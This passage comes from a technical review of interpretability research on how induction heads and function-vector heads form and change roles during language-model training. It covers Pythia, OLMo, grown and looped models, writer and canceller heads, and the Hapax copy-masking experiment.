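where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the residual stream at the $i$-th output and $W_{OV}$ holds the head's output-value weights. When $W_{OV}$ copies, this sum raises the scores of "Paris", "Lima" and "Tokyo", all of which are wrong for Italy. But averaging also preserves what the three vectors have in common, such as the fact that they all represent capital cities. If training changed $W_{OV}$ so that it passed on the common part and suppressed the individual names, the head would write something that helps with any country. Its attention on few-shot prompts could remain exactly as it was.

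By the same reasoning, even an ordinary copying head might have a slightly positive FV score. The score uses the head's average output over many prompts, which for the capitals task would mix many capitals together. Inserting this average could make all capitals a little more probable, including the correct one. This may be part of why induction heads rank fairly high on the FV score.

However, two of the tasks that Todd and colleagues tested show that a function vector must contain more than a mixture of outputs. In one, the model must name the next item in a series, and in the other, the previous item. Both tasks use days, months, letters and numbers as outputs, so the averages of their outputs should be nearly the same. Yet when GPT-J was given "Sunday" and no examples, it answered "Monday" with the next-item vector and "Saturday" with the previous-item vector. Without either vector, it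 repeated "Sunday".

These vectors must therefore carry information about how each output relates to its input. A head that reads mainly from the outputs can obtain this information only if earlier layers have written it there. For an induction head to become an FV head, its output weights would have to change, and earlier layers would also have to learn to record, at "Monday", that it is the day after the input.

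Later layers also do part of the computation. When Todd and colleagues added the capitals vector to GPT-J and gave it South Africa, the log-probability of "Pret", the beginning of "Pretoria", rose by 4.7, while that of "London" rose by only 1.3, even though "London" is one of the words the vector most directly encodes. The vector evidently led the model to look up the country's capital, rather than merely promoting capitals in general.

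The induction score depends only on where the head attends, so a change in what the head writes would also fail to explain why the score falls. The score could fall without affecting the head's behavior on few-shot prompts if the head stopped matching identical tokens and started matching tokens with the same role, such as the position where an answer is due. A random sequence has no such roles, so the head would score low on it while still attending to the outputs in a few-shot prompt. Several of the ten strongest FV heads in the fully trained GPT-J behave this way. It is unknown whether any of them used to match identical tokens, but a researcher could test for such a change in the Pythia models by measuring how much the final token attends to the example outputs at each checkpoint and comparing this with the induction score.

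### Symbolic induction heads

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that seem to match by role in this sense. The researchers studied Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, on a task with two possible rules. Each example has three items, and the third repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). The model sees two complete examples and must finish another. After "cup, lamp, cup" and "road, fish, road", the correct completion of "king, sand" is "king". The earlier examples don't contain "king", so the model cannot find the answer by checking what followed it there. Llama3-70B was right 95% of the time, even though the researchers drew the items at random from its vocabulary.

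Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages:

- In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the items within each example and represent an item by its role, such as "same as the first".
- In intermediate layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the roles in the completed examples to predict the role of the missing item.
- In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the item in the current example that has this role, and the model outputs it.

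To find heads of the middle type, the researchers needed to distinguish a head that carries a role from one that carries a word. They used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules. For example, an ABA prompt may end with "king, sand" and an ABB prompt with "sand, king", so the correct next word is "king" in both. They took a head's output at the final position of the ABB prompt and inserted it into the ABA prompt. If the head carries the word "king", the answer should stay the same. If it carries the instruction to repeat the second item, the model should lean towards "sand", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. A head's score is how much this insertion raises "sand" relative to "king" in the model's output.

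A few heads in the intermediate layers had this effect. From the final position, they attended to the last item of each complete example, much as FV heads attend to the example outputs. Removing them in order of score quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all heads were gone.

Yang and colleagues then compared these scores with the two older measures. Across the model's heads, the correlation was 0.82 with the FV score and only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score. They conclude that symbolic induction heads are essentially the heads that produce function vectors, and that ordinary induction heads are a different set.

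The high correlation of 0.82 is less surprising than it would be if the FV scores had come from translation or antonyms. The researchers computed the FV scores on the same ABA and ABB rules, and both scores measure how a head's output at the final position affects the answer. The roles are also not fully abstract, since these heads' outputs still contain some information about the particular words.

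The correlation of 0.13 is consistent with the high percentiles that Yin and Steinhardt found. A correlation across thousands of heads depends heavily on the heads that score low on everything, while the percentiles describe only the top 2%. The models and tasks also differ.

The study makes it easier to see how an induction head could become an FV head. On this account, an FV head still performs induction, because it finds an earlier case like the present one and uses what happened there, but it works on roles that earlier layers have computed. Symbol abstraction heads would supply the kind of relation between input and output that a copying head lacks. An induction head might then change gradually, as roles become available in its input and prove more useful than exact matches. But Yang and colleagues examined only a finished model. Symbolic induction heads could equally have formed without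 ever matching identical tokens, and the weak correlation with prefix matching is just as consistent with that.

### Two conjectures about the transition

One of Yin and Steinhardt's two explanations for their results is the conjecture that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. On this view, the model learns the simpler induction mechanism first, and the FV mechanism gradually takes over as it forms and proves better at few-shot tasks. In their summary for general readers, they call induction heads a possible "stepping stone".

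The individual trajectories are the best support for this view. Yin and Steinhardt also cite the one-way pattern, the later appearance and deeper location of FV heads, and the small effect of removing induction heads from finished models, but this evidence is weaker. The one-way pattern largely follows from the timing. One would expect a more complex mechanism to appear later and in deeper layers whether or not it grew out of a simpler one. And removing the induction heads would have just as little effect if induction had never contributed to few-shot tasks.

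Yin and Steinhardt concede that the FV heads that never showed high induction scores are a problem for this conjecture. These heads could have had a brief induction phase between two of the few checkpoints. But the heads that do change from induction heads into FV heads kept their high induction scores long enough to appear in the plots, so a missed phase would have to be unusually short. If some FV heads formed without an induction phase, a head can learn to carry a task representation without first learning to copy.

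The other conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some further mechanism. Heads that seem to change from induction heads into FV heads would then perform both functions, and their induction scores would fall because their attention has become more varied. This would explain why induction and FV scores are correlated in finished models. It also fits the gradual decline of the induction score, since a head with a lower score attends less to the token induction would copy but may still do some copying.

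Yin and Steinhardt use their ablations to argue against this conjecture. If FV heads needed induction to work, those that do little of it should matter less, yet removing FV heads outside the top 2% on induction still greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. The argument depends on how little induction those heads do. In the seven models without overlap, the ablation includes all the top FV heads, but most of them rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction. Some may still do some induction, so the ablation does not cleanly isolate FV heads that do none.

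A more direct test would use text in which copying and task inference give different answers, and check whether a converted head still promotes the copied token when the text repeats. It should do so only if it still performs induction alongside its new function. Both conjectures may also be correct for different heads, or for the same head at different times, since a head that changes gradually would perform both functions for a while.

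Neither conjecture settles whether learning to copy helps a model learn to infer tasks. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction "facilitates" the FV mechanism, which could mean that the model reuses heads whose earlier training on copying gives them a useful starting point. It could also mean that having induction anywhere in the model makes FV heads easier to learn, even those that never did induction. The trajectories provide evidence about reuse, and the FV heads with consistently low induction scores are evidence against it as a general rule. But the trajectories don't show whether induction helps in the broader way.

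Reuse of induction heads would not show that they are necessary for FV heads to form either. FV heads might develop from induction heads because these already read from the right positions, but develop just as quickly from other heads if no induction heads existed. Testing this requires changing the training. Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training to see how FV heads develop, and a later experiment pursued the same question by leaving copying out of the training loss.

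## The order of emergence in grown and looped models

The Pythia models share one design and one body of training text, so the order in which their heads appeared might be specific to them. Kapl and colleagues computed the same two scores on models with other designs and data, in a study of depth growth and looping, which are two ways of reusing layers. Depth growth is also useful for studying whether heads change roles, because it copies heads during training and researchers can trace each copy to its original.

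### Growing and looping a transformer

An ordinary ("dense") transformer has all its layers from the first training step. Depth growth starts with a shallow model, trains it for a while, duplicates a block of layers, and repeats this until the model reaches its full depth. The method MIDAS, from *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024), duplicates the middle block. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, proposed a variant called LIDAS, which copies the layers around the exact middle even when they belong to two different blocks. With blocks of four, LIDAS turns a model with layers 0 to 7 into one with twelve layers, in the order

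$$[0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5,\; 2, 3, 4, 5,\; 6, 7]$$

The copies begin with identical weights, then train independently and can drift apart.

A looped model instead runs the same block of layers several times whenever it processes a text, and these runs share one set of weights throughout training. The main looped model in the study has ten ordinary layers, a block of eight that runs twice, and then ten more ordinary layers. It therefore applies $10 + 8 \times 2 + 10 = 36$ layers but stores only 28.

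Despite this difference, the two methods lead to similar computation. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) found that in both grown and looped models, the contribution of attention rises and falls in a four-layer cycle, the size of the grown or looped block.

Each head in a looped block runs twice on every token, with different input each time, so it could in principle do induction on one pass and carry a task on the other. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) notes that heads in looped vision models switch roles in this way. In language models the passes look more alike. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared attention patterns over eight passes in four looped models and found that each layer's pattern most resembled its own pattern on other passes. The passes still differ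 in *SMELT* (2026), where the middle half of the layers runs twice and the second pass puts less attention on the attention sink and more on relevant content. Kapl and colleagues score each pass of a looped head separately, which allows for such differences.

### Three sizes and up to four designs

| Reference size | Layers | Heads | Training tokens | Designs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360M | 32 | 480 | 210 billion | dense, MIDAS, LIDAS, looped |
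| 1.7B | 24 | 768 | 419 billion | dense, MIDAS, LIDAS, looped |
| 3B | 36 | 576 | 100 billion | dense, LIDAS, looped |

The sizes are those of the dense models. The looped "3B" model has about 2.45 billion parameters, and its head count includes both passes. All three 3B models read the same text in the same order, a mixture of web pages in several languages, scientific writing, code and mathematics. Kapl and colleagues trained each model once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

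The grown 3B model started with four layers and reached 36 through eight duplications at increasingly long intervals. In the published schedule, the first duplication comes near step 2,760 of 42,400 and the last near step 29,200.

The researchers computed the FV score using 29 tasks and prompts with ten examples. In each 3B model, they then tracked the twelve heads with the highest final induction scores and, separately, the twelve with the highest final FV scores.

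### Function vector heads still come later

FV heads emerged later than induction heads in the 3B models. Kapl and colleagues do not say how much later, and they acknowledge that their regular checkpoints are too far apart to resolve the earliest induction transition. They generally saved the 3B models every 2,000 steps, and their curves for individual heads begin at step 2,000, after about 4.7 billion tokens. For this batch and context size, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads begin to form near step 315, after about 0.74 billion tokens. The true onset may have been later, since the context is twice as long as any used to fit the formula and the learning rate was still rising until step 2,000. The checkpoint spacing does not cast doubt on the order, but the curves would not show a head that did induction only during the first 2,000 steps.

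FV heads may have appeared sooner in the grown 3B model than in Pythia, where Yin and Steinhardt dated them to about 34 billion tokens. Early duplications in the grown model temporarily lowered both its induction scores and its FV scores, so some FV scores must already have been above zero. The first four of the eight duplications came within about 23 billion tokens. If the FV scores fell during that period, the delay was shorter than in Pythia, though the data and the tasks used to compute the FV scores also differ.

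The FV score also changed differently later in training. In Pythia it climbed until training ended. In the grown 3B model it peaked higher than in the dense model but finished lower, even though the grown model ended with better few-shot performance. One possible reason is that the score tests one head at a time. If several copies of a head write similar task information, restoring only one may recover little.

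Growth multiplies the heads that do induction, and the grown 3B model developed both higher induction scores and a higher peak FV score than the dense one. This doesn't show that induction helps FV heads to form, because the grown model also had far fewer layers for much of its training, which could affect either kind of head without one helping the other.

A smaller experiment shows that depth alone can affect how early a model learns. Kapl and colleagues trained models to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images, and the labels changed between sequences. A four-layer model learned the task earlier than a dense twelve-layer model, and so did the grown and looped models. The correct label always appears in the sequence, so a model can solve the task by finding a matching image and copying its label. The result therefore shows how soon models learn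 to copy from context, but gives little evidence about tasks whose answers are absent from the prompt.

### Tracing copied heads to their ancestors

In the grown 3B model, the twelve strongest final induction heads descend from only four heads of the original four-layer model. Ten come from L2H9 and L2H10 (heads 9 and 10 in layer 2, counting from zero). Both already had high induction scores before the first duplication, although the only plotted evidence is a single checkpoint, at step 2,000. The other two ancestors scored low at first, and their line acquired induction later.

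The twelve strongest final FV heads descend from eight ancestors. Two of the twelve descend from L3H13 and four from L3H15, both in the last layer of the four-layer model.

The LIDAS rule turns each of the 64 original heads into nine versions, counting the original, spaced four layers apart. Twelve heads drawn at random from the finished model would come from an average of about eleven ancestors. The strongest induction heads are therefore much more closely related than chance would predict, and the strongest FV heads somewhat more. FV heads may be less closely related than induction heads because they took on their role later, when more of the copies had diverged. Position could also contribute, since a copy near the end of the model has few later layers to act on its output.

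The two dominant induction lines, L2H9 and L2H10, produced at most two of the twelve strongest FV heads, because L3H13 and L3H15 account for six and the other six each come from a different ancestor. Yet the finished model has eighteen versions of L2H9 and L2H10, and ten of these are among its twelve strongest induction heads. The copies could change for up to 39,600 steps, but most of them kept doing induction.

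This is some evidence against the idea that heads normally become strong at induction and then lose that strength later in training. However, it comes from one training run, and related heads are not independent cases. Selection also biases it, because the researchers found L2H9 and L2H10 by starting from heads that were still strong at induction when training ended. The four ancestors would therefore not include an early induction head whose copies had all changed roles.

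For the same reason, the ancestries do not show that FV heads began as something other than induction heads. L3H13 and L3H15 could have had high induction scores in the four-layer model and lost them later. Kapl and colleagues selected one set of heads by induction score and another by FV score, and for each set they plotted only that score over training. Yin and Steinhardt had plotted both scores for each head. If a head in the 3B models changed from induction to the FV role, the induction plot would omit it because its final induction score was too low, and the FV plot would not show its earlier induction score.

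Kapl and colleagues publish maps of both scores for every head in the finished models. These can show whether a final FV head still does induction, but not whether it used to. The missing measurement, which would take little work, is the induction scores of the eight FV ancestors at step 2,000 and of their descendants at later checkpoints. If L3H13 and L3H15 scored high at step 2,000, half of the strongest FV heads would have an induction head as their ancestor. If they scored low then and their descendants never scored high, those six FV heads would have formed without a visible induction phase.

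### Few-shot performance and token loss move apart

Kapl and colleagues also tracked both measures of in-context learning. Few-shot performance, scored on 19 tasks by word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, improved during training. The grown 3B model trailed the dense model at first and later overtook it. Token-loss difference, averaged over small windows around the 50th and 500th tokens, declined in every model.

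Kapl and colleagues attribute the decline in token-loss difference to uneven improvement, in which the models got better at predicting both early and late tokens but improved more on the early ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.7 around the 50th token and from 2.6 to 2.4 around the 500th. Both predictions have improved, but the difference has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.3. Judged by this difference alone, the models would seem to be losing in-context ability while they were getting better at few-shot tasks.

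The researchers then ablated each type of head in the finished models, sparing the top 2% of the other type as Yin and Steinhardt did. In all three 3B models, removing FV heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but reduced token-loss difference less. The difference between the two types of head found in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 therefore also holds in models that acquired their depth differently.

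Induction heads mattered more in the grown and looped models than in the dense one. When a larger share of heads was removed, losing induction heads lowered few-shot performance more in those models. With 9% of heads removed, the per-token damage from losing FV heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing along the text. In the grown and looped models, losing induction heads eventually did more damage than losing FV heads, but in the dense model FV heads remained more important throughout.

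Yin and Steinhardt's objection to earlier ablations could also apply to the few-shot part of this result. Ablating 9% of the heads in a 3B model removes 51 heads, but the exclusion rule spares only the top 11 FV heads, so some of the 51 may also have fairly high FV scores. If induction and FV scores overlap more in the grown and looped models, ablating their induction heads would remove more task information and make these models appear to depend on copying more than they do. Ablating only heads with low FV scores, instead of sparing a fixed number of top FV heads, would distinguish this effect from a greater dependence on copying.

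## What early induction heads become in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Yin and Steinhardt's plots of individual heads leave out any early induction head that had low induction and FV scores at the end of training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu tested every head separately at up to ten checkpoints in each of three models, so the data include the early induction heads whatever they became later.

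All three models use about a billion parameters for each token. Pythia 1B has 128 heads and was trained on 300 billion tokens. OLMo 1B has 256 heads and was trained on about 3 trillion. OLMoE 1B-7B also has 256 heads and was trained on about 5 trillion. It has 7 billion parameters in total because each layer contains 64 "expert" feed-forward networks, but each token passes through only eight of them.

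### The selectivity measure

Xu's test sequences contain 256 random tokens. A pair A B occurs somewhere in the sequence, and the last token is a second A, so induction would predict B. A head's induction selectivity compares its attention from the last token to B with its attention to the other positions:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to B}}{\text{average attention to each other position}}$$

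A head with no preference scores 1. A head that gives B 40% of its attention and spreads the rest evenly over the other 255 positions scores 0.40 / (0.60 / 255) = 170. Xu counts a head as an induction head if it scores at least 50, which requires about 16% of its attention to be on B when the rest is spread evenly.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), which introduces the measure, gives a slightly different formula, whose denominator is the attention each position would get if attention were spread uniformly. Selectivity under that formula could not exceed 255 on these sequences, but the paper reports values in the millions for some previous-token heads. The published values therefore seem to be based on the head's actual attention to the other positions, as in the formula above.

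The same ratio works for other attention patterns when B is replaced with the previous token, the first token of the sequence, or the earlier occurrence of the current token. A head can score high on several patterns. Like Yin and Steinhardt's induction score, selectivity measures where a head attends, not what it writes.

### An overlap of about a third

Induction heads appeared early in all three models, but the heads that did induction at the end were often different ones. Xu compared the two sets with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads that belong to both sets by the number that belong to at least one:

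$$J = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|E \cup F|}$$

Here $E$ is the set of induction heads at the first checkpoint that has any, and $F$ is the set at the last checkpoint. In Pythia, $E$ had five heads and $F$ had three. Two of the six distinct heads, L4H4 and L7H1, were in both sets, so the index was 2/6, or 0.33. The index was also 0.33 in OLMo, and it was 0.29 in OLMoE, which fits five early heads, four final heads and two in common (2/7). With cutoffs between 30 and 100 instead of 50, the index stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

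Similar index values can come from different changes in the set. In OLMo, the set grew from one head to three, so the index is 1/3 even though the early head kept its role. In Pythia and OLMoE, three of the five early heads in each model dropped out. This loss rate is more relevant than the index to whether heads change roles, but it is based on ten heads in two models.

These are the heads that dropped out and that *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* describes individually:

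| Head | Induction selectivity, first set | Induction selectivity, end of training | Main target at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia L5H7 | 164 | about 50 | first token |
| OLMoE L7H15 | 165 | 3 | earlier occurrence of the current token |
| OLMoE L6H1 | 156 | 1 | earlier occurrence of the current token |
| OLMoE L10H2 | 59 | 20 | first token |

After about 6 billion tokens, L5H7 in Pythia was nearly as strong an induction head as L4H4, which scored 172 and remained the model's strongest to the end of training. L7H15 and L6H1 were the two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE. Other heads developed the induction pattern late. L7H0 in Pythia was not among the early induction heads but finished with a score of 113, and L9H8 in OLMoE rose from 25 to 165.

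Heads with other functions also change during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked several kinds of head through the training of Pythia models. One kind, successor heads, raises the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". These heads help a model complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Their successor behaviour eventually weakened, but the models did not get worse at the task. The study also found that, for another task, the overall algorithm stayed the same while the heads carrying it out changed.

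Turnover may slow or stop once a model is well trained. Xu examined a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters that switched to a different collection of web text late in training. The same five heads did induction before the switch and about half a billion tokens after it. But that is a short continuation, and both collections consist of English web pages.

### Attention sinks and duplicate-token heads

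The early induction heads that dropped out became either attention sinks or duplicate-token heads. All three in Pythia became attention sinks, as did L10H2 in OLMoE. L7H15 and L6H1 became duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its earlier occurrence. In the sequence A B … A, a duplicate-token head attends from the second A to the first A, whereas an induction head attends from the second A to B.

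To test whether these heads still contributed to induction, Xu set their outputs to zero and measured how often the model ranked B first. For comparison, Xu also removed random heads from the same layers. At the first checkpoint with induction heads, removing Pythia's three decaying heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, removing them raised accuracy by 0.3 points, a change no larger than random removals produced. In OLMoE, removing the decaying heads lowered accuracy by 10.3 points early on and still lowered it by 4.0 points at the end.

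What each head became seems to explain this difference. Removing only the duplicate-token head L6H1 from the finished OLMoE model lowered performance by 3.1 points, while removing only the attention sink L10H2 lowered it by 0.3. Because both heads are in the same model, this suggests that OLMoE's expert networks do not cause the contrast with Pythia. But L10H2 had barely met the cutoff for an induction head, so it may never have contributed much. The Pythia heads are better evidence that becoming a sink can end a head's contribution, because removing them early in training seriously hurt performance.

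A third OLMoE head also suggests that duplicate-token heads contribute to induction. L3H15 had the duplicate-token pattern at every checkpoint and never scored above 1 on induction, yet removing it from the finished model caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. Xu concludes that finding the earlier occurrence is one step of induction, and that L6H1 and L7H15 therefore changed roles within the same mechanism. The basic two-head circuit does not need such a step, and the ablations do not trace how later heads use it. The layer order would allow later induction heads to use it. OLMoE's four final induction heads are in layers 5, 7, 9 and 12, all after L3H15 and three of them after L6H1.

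These losses look small because the models do poorly on the test. According to Xu, the finished Pythia model ranks B first in only 4.05% of the sequences, and OLMoE in 4.80%, so a loss of 4.0 points removes more than four-fifths of OLMoE's accuracy. Both models must once have scored above 10%, because their early losses were over 10 points. OLMoE's loss may therefore have shrunk from 10.3 to 4.0 points because the model had less accuracy to lose, and not because it depended less on these heads.

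Low accuracy also makes the Pythia result less certain. In a separate check, Xu removed eight larger random sets of heads from the fully trained model, and its accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%. With that much variation, a modest contribution from the three former induction heads would be hard to detect.

### Other reasons for a falling induction score

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* did not measure FV scores, so it cannot show whether any of the early induction heads became FV heads. It also gives two reasons, unrelated to task inference, why an induction score can fall. The argument that heads change roles therefore depends on the rising FV scores.

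In Pythia, attention sinks also spread while FV scores were rising. Attention sinks made up 11% of the heads in Pythia 1B after 6 billion tokens, 30% after 21 billion, 46% after 80 billion and 58% at the end of training. Yin and Steinhardt found that FV scores began to rise after about 34 billion tokens. Many heads would have attended less to other tokens at that time whether or not they were learning to carry a task.

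However, a head that looks like a sink in this test could still be an FV head. By the end of training, all eight heads in layer 4 of Pythia 1B attended more strongly to the first token than to any other target. One of them, L4H4, was the strongest remaining induction head, so attending to the first token evidently does not rule out another function, even on the same sequences.

A head may also be idle on random tokens but active on other text. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B attends to various tokens in computer code but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia text. They reproduced this behaviour in a one-layer model. The model had to predict the next token from fixed probabilities, which its MLP could do alone, except after a few trigger tokens, when it had to copy the token before the trigger, which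 required the attention head. The head attended to that preceding token after a trigger and to the first token otherwise. The first token's value vector (what a head reads from a position) was unusually small, so attending there added almost nothing.

Because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, a head with nothing to contribute still has to attend somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on a similar trigger task, a standard transformer must place nearly all its attention on the first token at some position without a trigger. Without the requirement that attention weights add up to 1, a transformer can solve the same task without this attention sink. An FV head could similarly attend to the first token until a few-shot prompt triggers it. On Xu's random sequences, it would then look like a head that had stopped working.

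There is some evidence that sinks are idle. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing single heads with high first-token scores had very little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. But removing one head at a time could also have little effect if several heads do the same job. Sinks with similar attention patterns can also differ in what they write. In vision models, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found that some contribute almost nothing and others send shared information to every position.

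The problem extends beyond sinks. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) studied the same three models on four multi-step tasks. In one, the model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task depended most on previous-token heads in Pythia, but on heads with two other attention patterns in OLMo and OLMoE. A head's attention pattern therefore does not reliably predict whether a task depends on it, even across models of similar size.

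Measuring the FV scores of all the early induction heads at the same checkpoints would settle much of this and show what proportion became FV heads. If L5H7's FV score rose as its induction score fell, its role clearly changed, and its attention to the first token on random sequences would be a side effect of the test. If its FV score stayed near zero and removing it did not affect few-shot accuracy, it stopped contributing. Yin and Steinhardt's scores for Pythia 1B can't replace these measurements because they come from the version trained on deduplicated text, where L5H7 may be a different kind of head.

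### Writers and cancellers

FV scores are also ambiguous, because heads that respond to a task do not always help with it. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied fully trained Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four examples, each with two digits from 0 to 7 and the label A or B, followed by two digits for the model to label. In the prompt "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", for example, the label is A when the digits add up to more than 7, so the answer is A. One family of rules used comparisons like this, and the other depended on whether the sum was divisible by a certain number.

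Wang measured how strongly a model favoured the correct label $y_+$ over the other label $y_-$:

$$R = \log p(y_+) - \log p(y_-)$$

Wang first looked for heads whose direct contribution to $R$ depended on the labels in the examples. Wang then compared pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules, and measured how much of the change in $R$ came from each head. Heads that accounted for at least 5% of the change, in the direction of the correct answer, are "writers", and those with at least as large an effect in the opposite direction are "cancellers". Across the three models and two families of rules, Wang found 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified under both families.

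On 500 new prompts for each combination of model and rule family, removing the cancellers raised $R$ by 0.13 to 0.29 nats, and removing the writers lowered it by 0.25 to 0.99 nats. On the comparison rules in the 410-million-parameter model, removing the writers lowered $R$ by 0.25 nats and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29 nats, but removing both groups left it unchanged. Measuring $R$ only after removing both groups together would therefore have missed their separate effects.

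Removing the cancellers also raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, with the largest gain from 54.6% to 61.4%. The models may not have inferred the rules better, however, because always answering B would give about 61% accuracy if the digits and comparison rules were equally likely. The intact models scored between 54.6% and 60.8% on these rules. On the divisibility rules, replacing the outputs of both writers and cancellers with their averages raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points, even though this discarded what the heads had read from each prompt. The consistent direction of the changes in $R$ is therefore better evidence for two groups of heads than the accuracy gains.

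Wang did not select these heads by FV score, and acknowledges that their overlap with FV heads in the usual sense is unknown. Wang's method selects heads by their direct effect on the answer, but Todd and colleagues found that function vectors work mainly by triggering computations in later layers. The method could therefore miss some of the strongest FV heads.

Still, the list allows a rough comparison with the induction heads in Pythia 1B, since Wang and Xu appear to have used the same version of the model. L7H0, which became an induction head late in training, is a writer for both families of rules. It may not need to represent the rule, because the labels A and B are already in the prompt and copying the right one would be enough. L5H7, the strong early induction head that became a sink, is neither a writer nor a canceller. This is only weak evidence that it didn't take on a new role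 in few-shot tasks, because Wang's method could miss some heads.

### What an averaged FV score can hide

The same head can help with one task and hinder another. In the 410-million-parameter model, Wang removed the cancellers for the comparison rules while the model was naming antonyms. The correct answer's score fell by 1.56, so the group had been helping with this task. On country capitals, the same group still suppressed the correct answer.

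Yin and Steinhardt's FV score is an average over 37 tasks, and positive and negative effects can cancel in it. If $S_t$ is a head's FV score on task $t$ and there are $n$ tasks, the average is

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\max(S_t, 0) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\max(-S_t, 0)$$

The first term is the head's average support for correct answers, and the second is its average suppression of them. A training curve of $\bar{S}$ shows only the difference between the two.

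Suppose a head has no effect on two tasks at an early checkpoint and later scores 0.04 on antonyms and −0.04 on capitals (these numbers are invented). Its average is zero at both checkpoints, so the curve stays flat although the head now affects both tasks. If the head then stops suppressing capitals, its average rises to 0.02. On the curve, the head would seem to be learning to carry a task only now, although its effect on antonyms has not changed. This could explain some of the delay between induction heads and FV heads.

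Another problem is that Yin and Steinhardt's curves for each model average over only the 2% of heads with the highest FV scores at each checkpoint. This group would exclude heads that mostly suppress correct answers, however strong their effects. An induction head that became a canceller would therefore seem to have lost its old role without gaining a new one, like the heads that became sinks.

Ranking heads by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, would not solve this. When Wang took the top 20 heads in each model by this ranking, the lists for the comparison rules included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. The lists for the divisibility rules included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. A curve based on size alone could therefore track mostly helpful heads on one set of tasks and mostly harmful ones on another.

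It is unknown how much cancellation the Pythia curves contain. Wang studied only finished models, so the results do not show when cancellers form. Wang's test also removes a head while the model processes a normal prompt, whereas the FV score comes from inserting the head's average output into a prompt with shuffled labels. A canceller in Wang's test therefore need not have a negative FV score. Yin and Steinhardt's method already computes a separate score for each task before averaging, so plotting those signed scores at each checkpoint would show whether the late rise comes from growing support or fading suppression.

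## The Hapax experiment: training with copying left out of the loss

Checkpoints of normally trained models show the order in which heads appear, but not what would have happened if the models had little reason to learn copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tested this by removing from the loss the tokens that an induction head could predict, then checking whether the model still learned tasks such as naming a country's capital. They call the method Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Their revised paper, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2026), updates the results they first posted in November 2025.

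If induction heads are a necessary early form of function vector (FV) heads, a model trained this way should fail at such tasks or learn them later.

### The masking rule

In ordinary training, a language model predicts every token from the tokens before it, and the loss averages its errors over all of them. Hapax drops a token from this average if the same token has already followed the same predecessor within the context window of 2,048 tokens. For a text $x_1 \dots x_T$, the dropped positions are

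$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

and the loss is the average over the set $\mathcal{U}$ of remaining positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \log p(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})$$

Tokens dropped from the loss remain in the model's input, so the model can still use them to predict later tokens, but its predictions of the dropped tokens provide no training signal.

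In the sentence "the cat saw the dog and the cat slept", with each word as one token, the rule drops only the second "cat" from the loss, because "the cat" has occurred before. The "the" in front of it still counts toward the loss, since induction cannot predict where a repetition will begin. "Slept" counts too, because "saw" followed the first "cat".

Whenever induction can make a prediction for a counted word in this sentence, the prediction is wrong. After the second "the", an induction head predicts "cat", but the next word is "dog". After the second "cat", it predicts "saw", but the next word is "slept". The same holds for any text, because the rule drops every token that repeats an earlier continuation. A model can therefore lower its Hapax loss by finding the token that induction would copy and lowering its probability.

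The formula implies that Hapax removes the reward for copying and also rewards avoiding the token that would be copied. To avoid that token, a head has to match the current token with its earlier occurrence, as an induction head does, and needs to differ from an induction head only in what it writes.

### Models and controls

Şahin and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the architecture, settings and data of the Pythia models. A normal model and a Hapax model started from the same random weights and trained for 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens, about 14% of Pythia's full training. The rule dropped 31.7% of the tokens from the Hapax model's loss.

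Leaving so many tokens out of the loss might weaken copying no matter which tokens they were, so the researchers also trained a control model with randomly chosen tokens left out.

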